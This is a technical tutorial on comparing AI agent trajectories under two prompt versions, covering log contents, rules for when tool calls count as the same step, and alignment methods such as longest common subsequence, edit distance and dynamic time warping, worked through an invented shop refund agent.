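# Comparing AI agent trajectories under two versions of a prompt

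## What a trajectory records and how two prompt versions are compared

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function, and choosing its next step based on what they return. Its developers steer it largely through a prompt, a set of standing instructions. When they edit the prompt, they usually rerun some test tasks and check whether the results changed. A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did in one attempt at a task. Comparing trajectories from the old and new prompts can show how the agent's behaviour changed, even where its results stayed the same.

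### The agent loop

The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the scaffold, does everything else. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes how the scaffold sends the model a request, executes any tool call in the response, and feeds the result into the next request, until the model has an answer for the user. Each request is a list of messages, and each message has one of four roles: a system message contains the standing instructions (the system prompt), a user message contains what the person typed, an assistant message contains an earlier response from the model, and a tool message contains the result of a call. The scaffold sends the whole accumulated list each time, so the model normally reads the system prompt again at every step. The first visible effect of an edit to that prompt may therefore appear at any step.

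In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent with six tools: `get_order`, `get_customer`, `read_policy`, `view_photo`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to check the policy before any refund. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The model reads both, writes a line of reasoning about needing the order details, and emits a call to `get_order` with the number 4417. The scaffold runs the lookup and appends the order record to the list. On the next pass, the model reads the updated list and calls `read_policy`. It then views the customer's photo, refunds 40 dollars and sends an email, and the run ends.

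Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, write the same loop in symbols. Before round r the agent is in a state S_r, which includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and E_r, the condition of the outside world (files, databases, the clock). Then, lightly simplified:

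- Y_r ~ D(P(· | S_r))
- A_r = Parse(Y_r)
- O_r = Env(A_r; E_r)
- S_{r+1} = Update(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)

P stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the state. D is the procedure that picks tokens using those probabilities, and Y_r is the resulting text. The scaffold extracts an action A_r from the text, and the tool returns an observation O_r. The standing instructions are part of S, so editing them changes the probabilities of what the model will write but does not determine the text. The last line implies that once two runs have made one different call, they continue from different histories, so a later difference between them may be due more to the history than to the prompt.

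### What the log contains and what it lacks

A run is one execution of the agent on one task, and it consists of steps. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits a step into four parts: the thought, the tool chosen, the arguments passed to the tool, and the tool's output. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) uses three parts, treating the tool and its arguments as a single action. The difference matters mainly when deciding whether the same tool with different arguments counts as the same step.

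The lamp run is short, at five steps. Bouzenia and Pradel collected 120 trajectories from three coding agents and counted 2,822 steps, an average of about 23.5 per run. Reading two logs of that length side by side is slow, and reading fifty pairs is hardly practical.

The agent framework Harbor logs runs of Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and several other agents in its *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*. In this format, the refund step of the lamp run would be one record containing the step number, a timestamp and the model's name; the model's message and, where available, its reasoning; the call, with the function name `issue_refund` and its arguments (order 4417, 40 dollars); the tool's reply, linked to the call by an identifier; and the number of tokens used and their cost. Some scaffolds produce less structured logs. Bouzenia and Pradel had to write a separate parser for each of their three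 agents, and for one of them they could recover the steps only by searching the output for tool names and treating the text before each as the thought. Someone comparing two prompts inside one scaffold avoids most of this work.

Gaps in the logs are a bigger problem, especially for reasoning. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly keep inputs, results and measurements such as token counts, but keep reasoning and permissions much less consistently. This is partly because the companies that sell access to the models withhold the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on current Claude models. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning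 tokens from API users, though it bills for them and reports how many there were. Any reasoning text in a log from one of these models may well be a paraphrase, and two paraphrases can differ even when the underlying reasoning did not, so tool calls are a more reliable basis for comparison.

A chronological log shows the order of an agent's actions, but not which actions depended on earlier ones. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such logs obscure which data each action used and produced. In the lamp run, `read_policy` comes before `issue_refund`. That order is equally consistent with an agent that based the refund on the policy and one that fetched the policy only because the prompt required it and would have issued the refund anyway.

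The model may not have seen the full history, because in long runs many scaffolds compact it, replacing earlier messages with a summary to save space. Zheng and Yang point out that an agent may break a rule because the summary dropped the message that contained it, and that diagnosing this requires the original history and a way to tell which compaction removed the message. Hydari and Iqbal want logs to include the context as the scaffold constructed it for each request. They also ask for retries, validation results and the decisions of guardrails (automatic checks that can block an action). Without those, when the scaffold blocks and reroutes a call, it may look as if the model chose a different action.

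A comparison needs some information that is not in the sequence of steps. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines a trial record, which keeps the trajectory together with the prompts, the configuration requested and the configuration actually used, the software versions and how the run ended. The record is meant to help people tell a failure of the science from a failure of the machinery. For comparing prompts, the most important item is probably the exact text of the prompt used, because a label such as "new prompt" doesn't identify the version once the prompt has been edited several times.

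### Changing the prompt and nothing else

A prompt version is one fixed text of the agent's instructions, including any attached skill (a short document of instructions that the agent can load for a particular kind of task). Suppose the shop finds its support agent slow and rewrites the prompt. Version 1 includes an instruction to check the policy before any refund, and version 2 includes one to resolve refunds quickly. To learn what effect the rewrite had, the shop needs a paired design, in which it runs both versions on the same tasks with the same model, tools and starting state, so that the prompt is the only thing it has deliberately changed.

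The starting state is easy to get wrong. If the first run really refunds order 4417 in a shared test database, the second run starts with an order that has already been refunded, and the agent may sensibly do something else. The shop therefore has to reset the database between runs. Hydari and Iqbal apply a strict general rule that a repeated run with a live database, search index, clock or human in the loop is not the same experiment unless someone freezes those inputs or plays back recorded ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also documents significant differences in model responses when the batch size or the number or version of graphics processors changes. It is safer to run both prompt versions in the same week on the same set-up than to compare fresh runs with last month's logs.

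In few published studies do researchers edit one system prompt and then compare whole trajectories. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related studies, in which researchers add or remove a skill, reword the user's request, change the model or the scaffold, or repeat an identical run many times. Some of those results apply to prompt edits better than others.

Here is one run of the lamp task under each version.

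| Step | Run A (version 1) | Run B (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` (O) | `get_order` (O) |
| 2 | `read_policy` (P) | `get_customer` (C) |
| 3 | `view_photo` (V) | `issue_refund` (R) |
| 4 | `issue_refund` (R) | `read_policy` (P) |
| 5 | `send_email` (E) | `send_email` (E) |

Written as letters, the two runs are O P V R E and O C R P E. Both refund 40 dollars and send the customer the same message.

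The outcome of a run is whatever a final check covers, which may be an answer, a set of passed tests, or the state the agent left its environment in. It can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the lamp, a check would test whether order 4417 has a 40-dollar refund and might also cover the email. Run A and run B both pass, so this check shows no effect from the rewrite.

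Some checks also require certain tool calls. For a refund task much like this one, Anthropic sketches a test that requires calls to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. That is an improvement, but it would not distinguish these two runs. Even if the test also required `read_policy`, run B would pass, because it does read the policy, one step after issuing the refund. Someone has to look at the order of the calls to notice this.

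So the trajectories differ even though the outcomes do not. It is less clear whether the prompt is responsible, because two runs of the same version can also differ. Sampling is the most obvious reason. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy refund request, the model gives a probability of 0.64 to looking up the order and 0.20 to escalating the case, so about one run in five would escalate with nothing changed. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the decoder (the procedure that picks each token) always take the most likely one. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that scores still varied between identical runs of coding agents at that setting. One cause is the serving hardware, which processes many customers' requests together in batches. The make-up of a batch can alter the arithmetic just enough to flip a near-tie between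 two tokens. Thinking Machines Lab describes this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the lab's own test produced 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Live tools add more variation when a database row changes, a web page updates or a request times out.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend runs with a fixed random seed as a diagnostic control. These are useful for tracking down a bug in the scaffold, but less useful for comparing two versions of a prompt. A fixed seed reproduces a run only if the model also receives identical text, and with two prompt versions the model receives different text from the first request on. Runs of the two versions can therefore be matched by task but not individually, so the shop would want several runs of each version on each task.

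Before drawing a conclusion from the two lamp logs, a reviewer has to decide four things. The first is which steps correspond. Run A reads the policy at step 2 and run B at step 4, which could count as one step that moved or as two separate events, and `view_photo` seems to have no counterpart. The second is where the runs diverge. If any different call counts, they diverge at step 2, but a customer lookup looks harmless, so a reviewer might reasonably place the divergence at step 3, when run B pays the refund. The third is whether chance explains the difference. Ten more runs of version 1 might include a few that also pay before reading the policy, in which case the rewritten prompt had less effect than this pair suggests. The fourth is whether the difference matters. Both routes led to the same refund and the same email on order 4417, but they might not on an order that the policy excludes.

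## When two steps count as the same

Both lamp runs begin by calling `get_order` with the number 4417, and nobody would argue that those are two different steps. Suppose, though, that run B had refunded 45 dollars instead of 40. Both runs would still contain a call to `issue_refund` on order 4417. Whether a comparison reported any difference would depend on its rule for when two steps count as the same. The candidates, roughly from coarse to fine, are:

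- Same tool: both steps call `issue_refund`.
- Same tool and argument names: both calls supply an order and an amount, and neither adds, say, a reason.
- Same argument values: in both calls the order is 4417 and the amount is 40.
- Same target: both steps concern the same file, record or query, once someone has put paths and formats into a standard form.
- Same effect: both steps change or return the same thing, whichever tool does it.
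- Same state: after the step, the environment is in the same condition in both runs, however it got there.

The first three rules are nested, so two calls that match under a stricter rule also match under the looser ones. The other three don't fit into this nesting, since two calls can share a target without sharing a tool. They also take more work to apply, because someone has to interpret the call or inspect its consequences. Some fairly ordinary pairs of calls count as the same under one rule and different under another.

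| Pair | Tool | Argument names | Argument values | Target | Effect | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_user` for alice, or for bob | same | same | different | different | different | different |
| A search for "broken lamp refund", or for "damaged goods policy" | same | same | different | different | same if the results match | same |
| `cat policy.txt` in a shell, or `read_file` on that file | different | different | different | same | same | same |
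| One write to a file, or three that produce the same text | same, but one against three | same, but one against three | different | same, but one against three | different, taken singly | same at the end |
| Two parallel lookups, or the same two in reverse order | same if order is ignored | same if order is ignored | same if order is ignored | same if order is ignored | same if order is ignored | same |

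### Names and arguments

Comparing only tool names takes little computation, and some software does it. shadow's *align library*, part of a package for testing AI agents, has a function that computes the distance between two runs using only their lists of tool names. Under that rule, deleting bob's account counts as the same step as deleting alice's.

The package's core engine, shadow-diff, once had a similar weakness. It measured how far two runs differ using only tool names and argument names, so the two deletions got a difference of zero. The developers treated this as a bug and fixed it by hashing the argument values. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string that almost certainly changes if the text does. The engine now builds a token for each call from the tool's name, the argument names in alphabetical order, and the first eight bytes of a hash of the arguments with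 their values. The deletions become something like `delete_user(id|3f9a...)` and `delete_user(id|c07e...)`, which no longer match. Because the engine sorts the argument names, a call listing the order before the amount still matches one listing the amount first.

Two hashes either match or don't, so a mismatch does not show how much has changed. Refunds of 40 and 41 dollars get unrelated hashes, as do refunds of 40 and 4,000 dollars. To see the size of the change, a developer has to go back to the arguments, and shadow has another function that lists which ones the second call added, removed or changed. shadow-diff also does not standardise the values themselves before hashing, so `src/app.py` and `./src/app.py` count as different even though they usually name the same file.

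Parallel calls cause a different problem. An agent can request several calls in one response, such as `get_order` and `get_customer`, and their order is usually arbitrary because the model wrote both before it had either result. shadow-diff compares the calls in each response as an ordered list. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, then divides by the length of the longer list. If a response contains only these two calls, swapping them takes two changes, so the score is 2/2, or 1.0, the same as for two responses with no calls in common. However, shadow_core's *alignment.rs*, a module of the same engine, treats the calls in a response as an unordered set and scores the swap as zero.

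Ignoring the order is probably the better default for parallel calls, unless two calls write to the same record and one might overwrite the other. For calls in separate steps, a reviewer has to check whether the later call used the earlier one's result. Wu and colleagues look for identifiers, paths and web addresses from one call's output in the arguments of later calls, which is a reasonable start.

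shadow_core also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded cost. A change of tool costs 0.40 and a change in argument values costs 0.20, while any total up to 0.12 counts as noise. Calling `lookup` instead of `search` with the same query is therefore twice as large a difference as deleting bob instead of alice. That may suit a developer who mainly wants to know whether the workflow has changed shape, but it seems the wrong way round for anyone worried about bob. There is a gap in the value check, too. When a response calls one tool twice, the module compares the values of the first call only. If one run deletes alice and bob in a single response, and the other deletes alice and carol, the change does not register.

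A comparison can use one rule to pair steps and a stricter one to decide whether the paired steps are the same. *diff align.rs*, a module for comparing recorded agent sessions, pairs tool calls by name and then marks the pairs whose inputs or outputs differ. For example, if one session deletes bob and the other deletes alice, the module pairs the two deletions and shows them as a changed step, which is more useful than leaving both unpaired.

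### Canonical actions

Comparing arguments exactly can cause the opposite error, counting two steps as different when they do the same thing with different tools, such as `cat` and `read_file`. The usual remedy is to rewrite each step as a canonical action, a standard form that contains the type of action, its target and sometimes its effect. Reading policy.txt with either tool then becomes "read, policy.txt".

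Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a rule-based parser to sort the shell commands and tool calls in 143,209 coding agent runs into ten types of operation, such as searching, reading a file and running tests. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran inside Claude Code, 90.5% of its file reads went through the scaffold's own tools, compared with 5.5% in a more generic scaffold. Someone comparing only tool names would have wrongly concluded that the model had almost stopped reading files in the generic scaffold.

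That comparison changed the scaffold, whereas a prompt edit doesn't change the tools. But an agent with a shell can read a file in many ways, and one new line in the prompt about preferred commands could change how often it uses each without changing anything else about its behaviour.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked the parser on 500 actions against labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. It matched 82.4% of the labels for the type of operation, but only 68.8% for the kind of modification (creating, editing or deleting). These errors may be less serious in a prompt comparison, because a fixed parser gives identical commands the same label in both runs, even when the label is wrong. They matter when the two runs carry out the same action through different commands, which is the case that canonical actions are meant to handle.

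Matching steps also requires deciding how precise a target should be. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, write file paths relative to the project's main folder, so that the same file matches across different working directories. They note that matching by file can still be too coarse, because two runs may edit different functions in the same file. Their canonical actions also include effect labels, which show, for example, whether an edit survived, failed or was undone by a later one. Two steps match only if their types, targets and effects are all compatible.

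Treating too many different steps as the same can destroy evidence. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for turning recorded runs into fixed workflows, maps differently named tools onto one vocabulary before comparing anything. According to the paper, merging reads and writes on the same resource can erase the argument that proves one step depended on another.

Searches with different wording are harder to match, since standardizing paths and capitalization won't make "broken lamp refund" the same as "damaged goods policy". A reviewer could compare the results, and if both searches returned the same policy page, the wording probably mattered little. Alternatively, a language model could label the steps by purpose.

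*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind for the replies of customer-service agents. An airline agent may ask for a reservation code, a booking reference or a confirmation number, which all mean the same thing. A language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes one list of activities for the whole set, and gives each reply a label from that list, so replies that differ only in wording get the same label.

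The list needs to cover all the runs. *Skill Transfer* (2026), which compares strong and weak agents, has a model label both runs in one pass, because the same technique can get different labels in separate passes. In a prompt comparison, that inconsistency would look like an effect of the prompt. It would also be sensible to hide from the labelling model which prompt version produced each run.

But activity labels omit the details that matter most in a payment. Lin and colleagues found a retail agent that told a customer the price difference between two kettles was $7.01 when it was $8.01. In both the right and the wrong reply, the agent would be quoting a price difference, so the two could easily get the same label. The tests that Lin and colleagues generate therefore check values separately. They include prices and statuses that the agent gave in an earlier conversation, and a run fails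 if the agent gives a different one.

### Comparing states instead of steps

If an edit takes one write in one run and three in another, all of these rules leave two of the three writes unmatched. One solution is to let several steps match one. *HATS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a language model a rule of this kind. Under that rule, steps match if they are equivalent or reach the same sub-goal, and several steps that match the same step count as a single match.

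Only some repeated calls should be merged into one step, and *TraceCompiler* identifies them by their arguments. If the arguments change slightly from call to call until one succeeds, the earlier calls are retries and the last call represents them all. If the arguments differ systematically, as with one search for each song on a list, the calls are separate steps.

The alternative to matching steps is to compare what each run has produced so far. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. It analyses about 154,000 runs by 38 models in one scaffold, varying the model rather than the prompt. For the coding tasks with known fixes, it reconstructs the code after each edit and measures how much of a correct fix the code contains.

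They treat a fix P as a set τ(P) of changed lines, each stored with its file and a mark for whether the fix adds or deletes it. If d(t) is the set of lines that the agent has changed by time t, the distance to a solution is:

D(t) = 1 − max_P |d(t) ∩ τ(P)| / |τ(P)|

The fraction is the share of fix P already in place, and the maximum picks the closest known fix. D starts at 1, when the agent has changed nothing, and reaches 0 when the code contains every changed line of some correct fix. Most of the known fixes come from the runs. On the two benchmarks where fixes were collected most thoroughly, 21 models attempted each task five times, and every successful attempt supplied a fix.

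In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired a bug in Django, a web framework. After its first edit, the code contained two of the six changed lines in the closest known fix, so D fell from 1 to 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. After the second edit, a different fix was closest, and the code contained four of its eight changed lines, so D was 0.5. The third edit added the other four, bringing D to 0, where it stayed through three further refinements. If another agent made all eight changes in a single write, its D would drop directly from 1 to 0. A rule based on argument values would not match that write to any of Claude's first three edits, even though both agents arrived at the same fix.

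D has limits, most of which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. It compares text, not meaning, so a correct fix with different variable names can appear far from every known fix. File paths need standardising here too, because when the agent used absolute paths and the known fixes used relative ones, nothing matched and D stayed at 1. Extra changes do not affect D. That is reasonable for a stray comment, but it also applies to damaging edits elsewhere in the code, which Gupta and colleagues rely on the task's tests to catch.

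The shop could use this idea without a collection of known solutions by comparing its database and outgoing mail after each step of the two lamp runs. But this comparison would miss that run B issued the refund before it read the policy. In both runs the order goes from unrefunded to refunded, and then the customer gets an email. Looking up the order, reading the policy and viewing the photo change neither the database nor the mail, so the two sequences of states are identical apart from timing. Comparing states works well for writes, but it has to be combined with a comparison of steps if reads matter, as they do for most agents.

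### Choosing a rule

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, apply several rules to the same runs, which is rare. They gave one model written guidance for a task, called a runbook, and compared pairs of runs that shared a runbook with pairs that had different ones. This is close to comparing prompt versions, but it covers only two tasks, with 12 runs of one and 8 of the other. One task involved parsing Markdown text, and the other involved OpenFOAM, a fluid simulation program. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more alike.

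| What has to match | Markdown, same runbook | Markdown, different runbooks | OpenFOAM, same runbook | OpenFOAM, different runbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact commands | 19.1 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Programs used | 66.9 | 52.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Sequence of action types | 53.6 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 |

The rule in the first row is too fine. Two Markdown runs with identical guidance shared, on average, less than a fifth of their commands. A developer who saw only the 12.1 for different runbooks might conclude that the new guidance had greatly changed the agent's behaviour, when most of the difference would have appeared even with the same guidance. Many differences in arguments are harmless, and a report that lists all of them is nearly as hard to read as the raw logs.

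Errors from a matching rule that is too coarse are harder to notice than errors from one that is too strict. If two steps count as the same whenever both call the refund tool, a refund to the wrong customer or for ten times the amount appears in the report as an unchanged step, and reviewers have no reason to check it.

On OpenFOAM, the choice of rule reverses the result. Runs with the same runbook were more alike than runs with different runbooks when compared by exact commands, but slightly less alike when compared by programs or action types. Gaps of one or two points from eight runs could easily be noise, but someone free to pick the rule afterwards could use them to support the answer they wanted.

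For this reason, it would be wise to write the rule down before looking at the runs. This is an ordinary precaution, not an experimental finding, and some trajectory studies already take it. Shu and colleagues froze their detectors' thresholds before evaluating them. Badertdinov and Golubev finalised their parser before drawing the 500 actions used to check its accuracy, and left out the 1,475 runs they had used to debug it. The shop could likewise develop its rule on old logs, as long as it doesn't change the rule while comparing the two prompts.

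A second recommendation is to make the rule stricter for actions with lasting effects. A false alarm about a refund takes a reviewer a minute or two, while a missed one may cost the shop money. A false alarm about a lookup takes just as long to review, but lookups are far more common and much less is at stake in each. The labels Gupta and colleagues use for tool calls would help here, because they separate calls that only read from those that change scratch files, change the project's own files, or delete and reset things broadly.

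For the shop's agent, two lookups could match if they concern the same record, whatever tool or wording the agent used. Two refunds would match only if the order, amount and destination were identical after standardising formats, so that 40 matches 40.00 but not 45. Two emails would need the same recipient, amounts and promises, though the rest of the wording could vary. A step that fits none of these types should stay in the comparison, marked as unknown, for a person to check.

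## Aligning two sequences of steps

With a matching rule, each lamp run can be written as a string of letters. Run A, under the old prompt, is O P V R E, and run B, under the new one, is O C R P E. An alignment pairs steps of one run with steps of the other and may leave some unpaired. Most alignment methods were developed decades ago for text, speech and proteins. Even on these two five-letter strings, different methods identify different changes.

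### Matching by position

The simplest method compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on. The lamp runs agree at steps 1 and 5 and differ at steps 2, 3 and 4. This method is easy to explain, but a single extra step can misalign every step after it. If a run began with an extra customer lookup and then did exactly what run A did, its string would be C O P V R E, which doesn't match run A's O P V R E at any position.

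A stricter variant, the longest common prefix, counts only the steps that two runs share before their first mismatch. For the lamp runs, its length is 1. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Successes Make Good References?* that the prefix is attractive because, if two runs start in the same state and the environment responds deterministically, identical actions up to some step guarantee identical states up to that step. But the prefix ignores all later agreement, even when the mismatched action was redundant, failed without changing anything, or was part of a detour that the agent later reversed.

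### Longest common subsequence

A common subsequence is a list of steps that occur in both runs in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. The length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) is the largest number m for which there are positions i₁ < … < i_m in one run and j₁ < … < j_m in the other such that the steps at i_k and j_k match for every k from 1 to m. Tools that show the differences between two versions of a file often use the LCS.

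The lamp runs have an LCS of length 3, but there are two ways to reach it.

| Steps paired | Left over in run A | Left over in run B |
|---|---|---|
| O R E | P, V | C, P |
| O P E | V, R | C, R |

If the software picks O R E, its report matches the refund across the two logs and lists the policy read as removed from one place and added in another. If it picks O P E, the report matches the policy read and lists the refund as removed and added instead. Both reports describe the logs correctly, but a reviewer could have quite different worries depending on which one they skim.

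A theorem that Li, Kuang and colleagues prove offers a reason to prefer O R E. They show when two paired steps are certain to start from the same state. The runs must begin in the same state and follow the same deterministic rules, and the unpaired steps before each pair must lead both runs back to a common state. Under O R E, the steps between the order lookup and the refund are P and V in run A and C in run B. All three only read, so both refunds start from the same database. Under O P E, run B has already paid the refund before it reads the policy, and run A has not. That alignment pairs two policy reads that took place in different circumstances. (The theorem concerns the environment. The message history that the model sees differs between the runs in either case.)

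The same paper contains a rare practical comparison of alignment measures, though it concerns training rather than prompts. A teacher model corrects a student model's failed runs, and for each one it can consult a successful run of the same task. The researchers chose that successful run by LCS, by common prefix or by edit distance (explained below), among other methods. On the harder test set of ALFWorld, a simulated household, the smaller student then solved 85.8% of tasks with LCS, 74.6% with the common prefix and 70.1% with edit distance. LCS also beat the other two with a second student and on customer-service tasks for an airline. This is only indirect evidence, because choosing a training example differs from explaining a prompt edit. Still, it suggests that agreement after the first mismatch contains useful information, which a comparison that stops there would lose.

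### Edit distance

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the measure that shadow-diff applies to parallel calls: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of run A and the first j steps of run B. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other D(i, j) is the smallest of three totals:

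- 1 + D(i−1, j), for deleting step i of run A
- 1 + D(i, j−1), for inserting step j of run B
- s + D(i−1, j−1), for pairing the two steps, where s is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't

Filling in the cells from the top left gives this table, with run A down the side and run B along the top.

| | start | O | C | R | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| O | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
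| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| V | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In row R and column R, for example, the steps match, so pairing them adds nothing to the 2 in the cell diagonally above and to the left. The other two options would give 3 and 4. The bottom right cell contains the answer, 3.

To recover the alignment itself, the software works backwards from that cell, following the options that produced each minimum. Three routes lead back to the start:

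- Replace P with C, delete V, keep R, and insert P after it.
- Delete P, replace V with C, keep R, and insert P after it.
- Replace P with C, V with R, and R with P.

The last of these is the comparison by position, in which a refund "replaces" a photo. The alignment that keeps O P E needs four edits, because none of its deletions can be combined with an insertion into one substitution. Edit distance therefore rules it out, even though the higher count doesn't make it a worse account of the runs.

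Three edits matter more in a run of five steps than in a run of fifty, so comparisons commonly divide the number of edits by a length. *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that must plan cheap sequences of tool calls, divides by the length of the longer run, as shadow-diff does. For the lamp runs, that gives 3/5, or 0.6. The result lies between 0 and 1 because replacing every step of the shorter run and adding the rest takes no more edits than the longer run has steps.

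The divisor can change conclusions. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) examines a score from the Earth-Agent benchmark that divides the length of the common prefix by the length of the reference run. Any run that begins with the complete reference gets a perfect score, whatever it does next, so an agent that copied run A and then refunded the customer a second time would get one too. Among 1,532 combinations of task and agent configuration, 218 runs (14.2%) got a perfect score without matching the reference exactly. When Zhang and colleagues divided by the length of the longer run instead, a different configuration ranked first.

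### Equally good alignments

The three tied alignments all have 3 edits, but they place them differently. If a report says where the edits fell, its answer depends on which alignment the software happened to return.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used published pairs of agent runs from an earlier study, which had compared a run on an original set-up with a run on a perturbed version of it, a design fairly close to a prompt comparison. That study gave more weight to edits late in the run, on the grounds that some early uncertainty is normal and late deviations suggest unreliable execution. For each of the 1,586 pairs with at least one edit, Zhang and colleagues found every alignment with the minimum number of edits, then selected two by breaking ties in opposite directions. In 55.9% of pairs, the two alignments differed on whether the edits came early, in the middle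 or late in the run.

The problem remained after averaging. For one group of runs by the coding agent Codex, the average position of the edits could be anywhere from 22% to 80% of the way through, with no change in the number of edits. Repetition seems to be the main cause. If one run makes six shell calls with the same label and the other makes five, any of the six could be the extra one. The range tended to widen as a single action made up more of a pair of runs. Agents in the scaffold OpenHands, whose actions had more varied labels, had much narrower ranges than Codex.

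A coarse matching rule, such as labelling every command "shell", also produces more ties between alignments. One precaution that takes little computation is to recover the alignment twice, breaking ties in opposite directions, and to report the location of a change only if both alignments agree on it. Zhang and colleagues compute the full range of locations over all the best alignments, which is safer because two alignments can agree by chance.

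### Weighted costs

Plain edit distance treats every mismatch alike. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, published in 1970 for comparing proteins, fills in the same kind of table but lets the user set a score for each pair of items and a penalty for each gap (a step with no partner). It then finds the alignment with the highest total. An equivalent approach is to set penalties for both pairs and gaps and find the lowest total.

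*AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on whether agents follow required procedures, computes the distance between two sequences by adding 0 for each exact match, 0.5 for each call to the same tool with different arguments, and 1 for each different tool, insertion or deletion. In its worked example, the agent gets one argument wrong and makes one extra call, so the distance is 1.5. The paper converts a distance d into a training reward of exp(−d), which is about 0.22 in this example.

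These costs can fail to register a changed argument in the lamp runs. Suppose run B refunds 45 dollars instead of 40. The two alignments that pair the refunds now cost 3.5 because the amounts differ, but the comparison by position, which never pairs the refunds, still costs 3. The algorithm picks the alignment with the lowest cost, so the distance stays at 3 despite the changed amount. The half point for a wrong argument only counts if the chosen alignment pairs the two calls.

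One remedy is never to pair different tools and to give important actions a higher score. Suppose a matched refund scores 3 points, any other match scores 1, and each gap subtracts 1. Pairing O, R and E leaves four gaps and gives 5 − 4 = 1, while pairing O, P and E gives 3 − 4 = −1. If a refund with the wrong amount scores 2 points instead of 3, the first total drops to 0, but O R E still scores higher, so the software reports the changed amount. However, a reviewer who gave the 3 points to the policy read would get O P E. Because the weights determine which alignment the software reports, it is best to fix them, like the matching rule, before anyone looks at the results.

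*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) compares a model's reasoning about medical images with reference reasoning, and penalizes opening a gap more than extending one. If the penalty is 2 for opening a gap and 0.5 for each further step, four extra lookups in a row add 3.5, while the same four scattered through the run add 8. This suits agents reasonably well, because a four-step detour is usually one decision. Another way to group steps is to align runs phase by phase, as one audit of agent skills does.

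### Letting one step match several

The methods so far pair steps one to one, which is a problem when one write in one run corresponds to three in the other. Dynamic time warping, which researchers developed for recognising speech at different speeds, drops that restriction. Every step must have at least one partner, but it may have several, as long as the pairs keep their order. The recurrence is:

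W(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) }

The distance d(i, j) is 0 if steps i and j match and 1 if they differ. If each of the three writes counts as the same action as the single write, the total distance between the two runs is 0, which is probably what a reviewer wants.

On the lamp runs, the warping distance is 3 again. One of the best alignments pairs both the policy read and the photo in run A with the customer lookup in run B, and pairs run A's refund with both the refund and the late policy read in run B. None of this means much, because the method doesn't allow gaps and so pairs every step with another, even when it has no counterpart.

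Warping can also hide serious errors. A run that pays the same refund twice, O R R E, has a warping distance of 0 from one that pays it once, O R E. Warping is therefore risky for agents that can spend money or delete things, unless repeated writes are handled separately. It works better for reasoning text or exploratory searches, where one run may take several steps to do what another does in one.

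### When a step has moved

In the lamp example, the most important change is that the policy read moved from before the refund to after it. None of the alignments above can represent this move, because they all require paired steps to occur in the same order in both sequences. They can pair the two policy reads or the two refunds, but not both. Whichever step is left unpaired appears as a deletion in one place and an unrelated insertion in another.

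Some versions of edit distance also allow swapping neighbouring steps. One could then delete the photo, swap the policy read and the refund, and insert the customer lookup. This is still three edits, but one of them is now the swap that matters. Swaps help less when a step has moved far, because it needs one swap for every step it passes.

Another option is to ignore order while pairing and check it afterwards. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images and text, pairs calls to the same tool one to one by text similarity, regardless of where they occur in the run. On the lamp runs, this would pair the order lookups, the policy reads, the refunds and the emails, leaving only the photo and the customer lookup unpaired. Comparing the four pairs two at a time gives six comparisons, and in five of them the order is the same in both runs. Only the policy read and the refund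 change order, which is what the shop needs to know.

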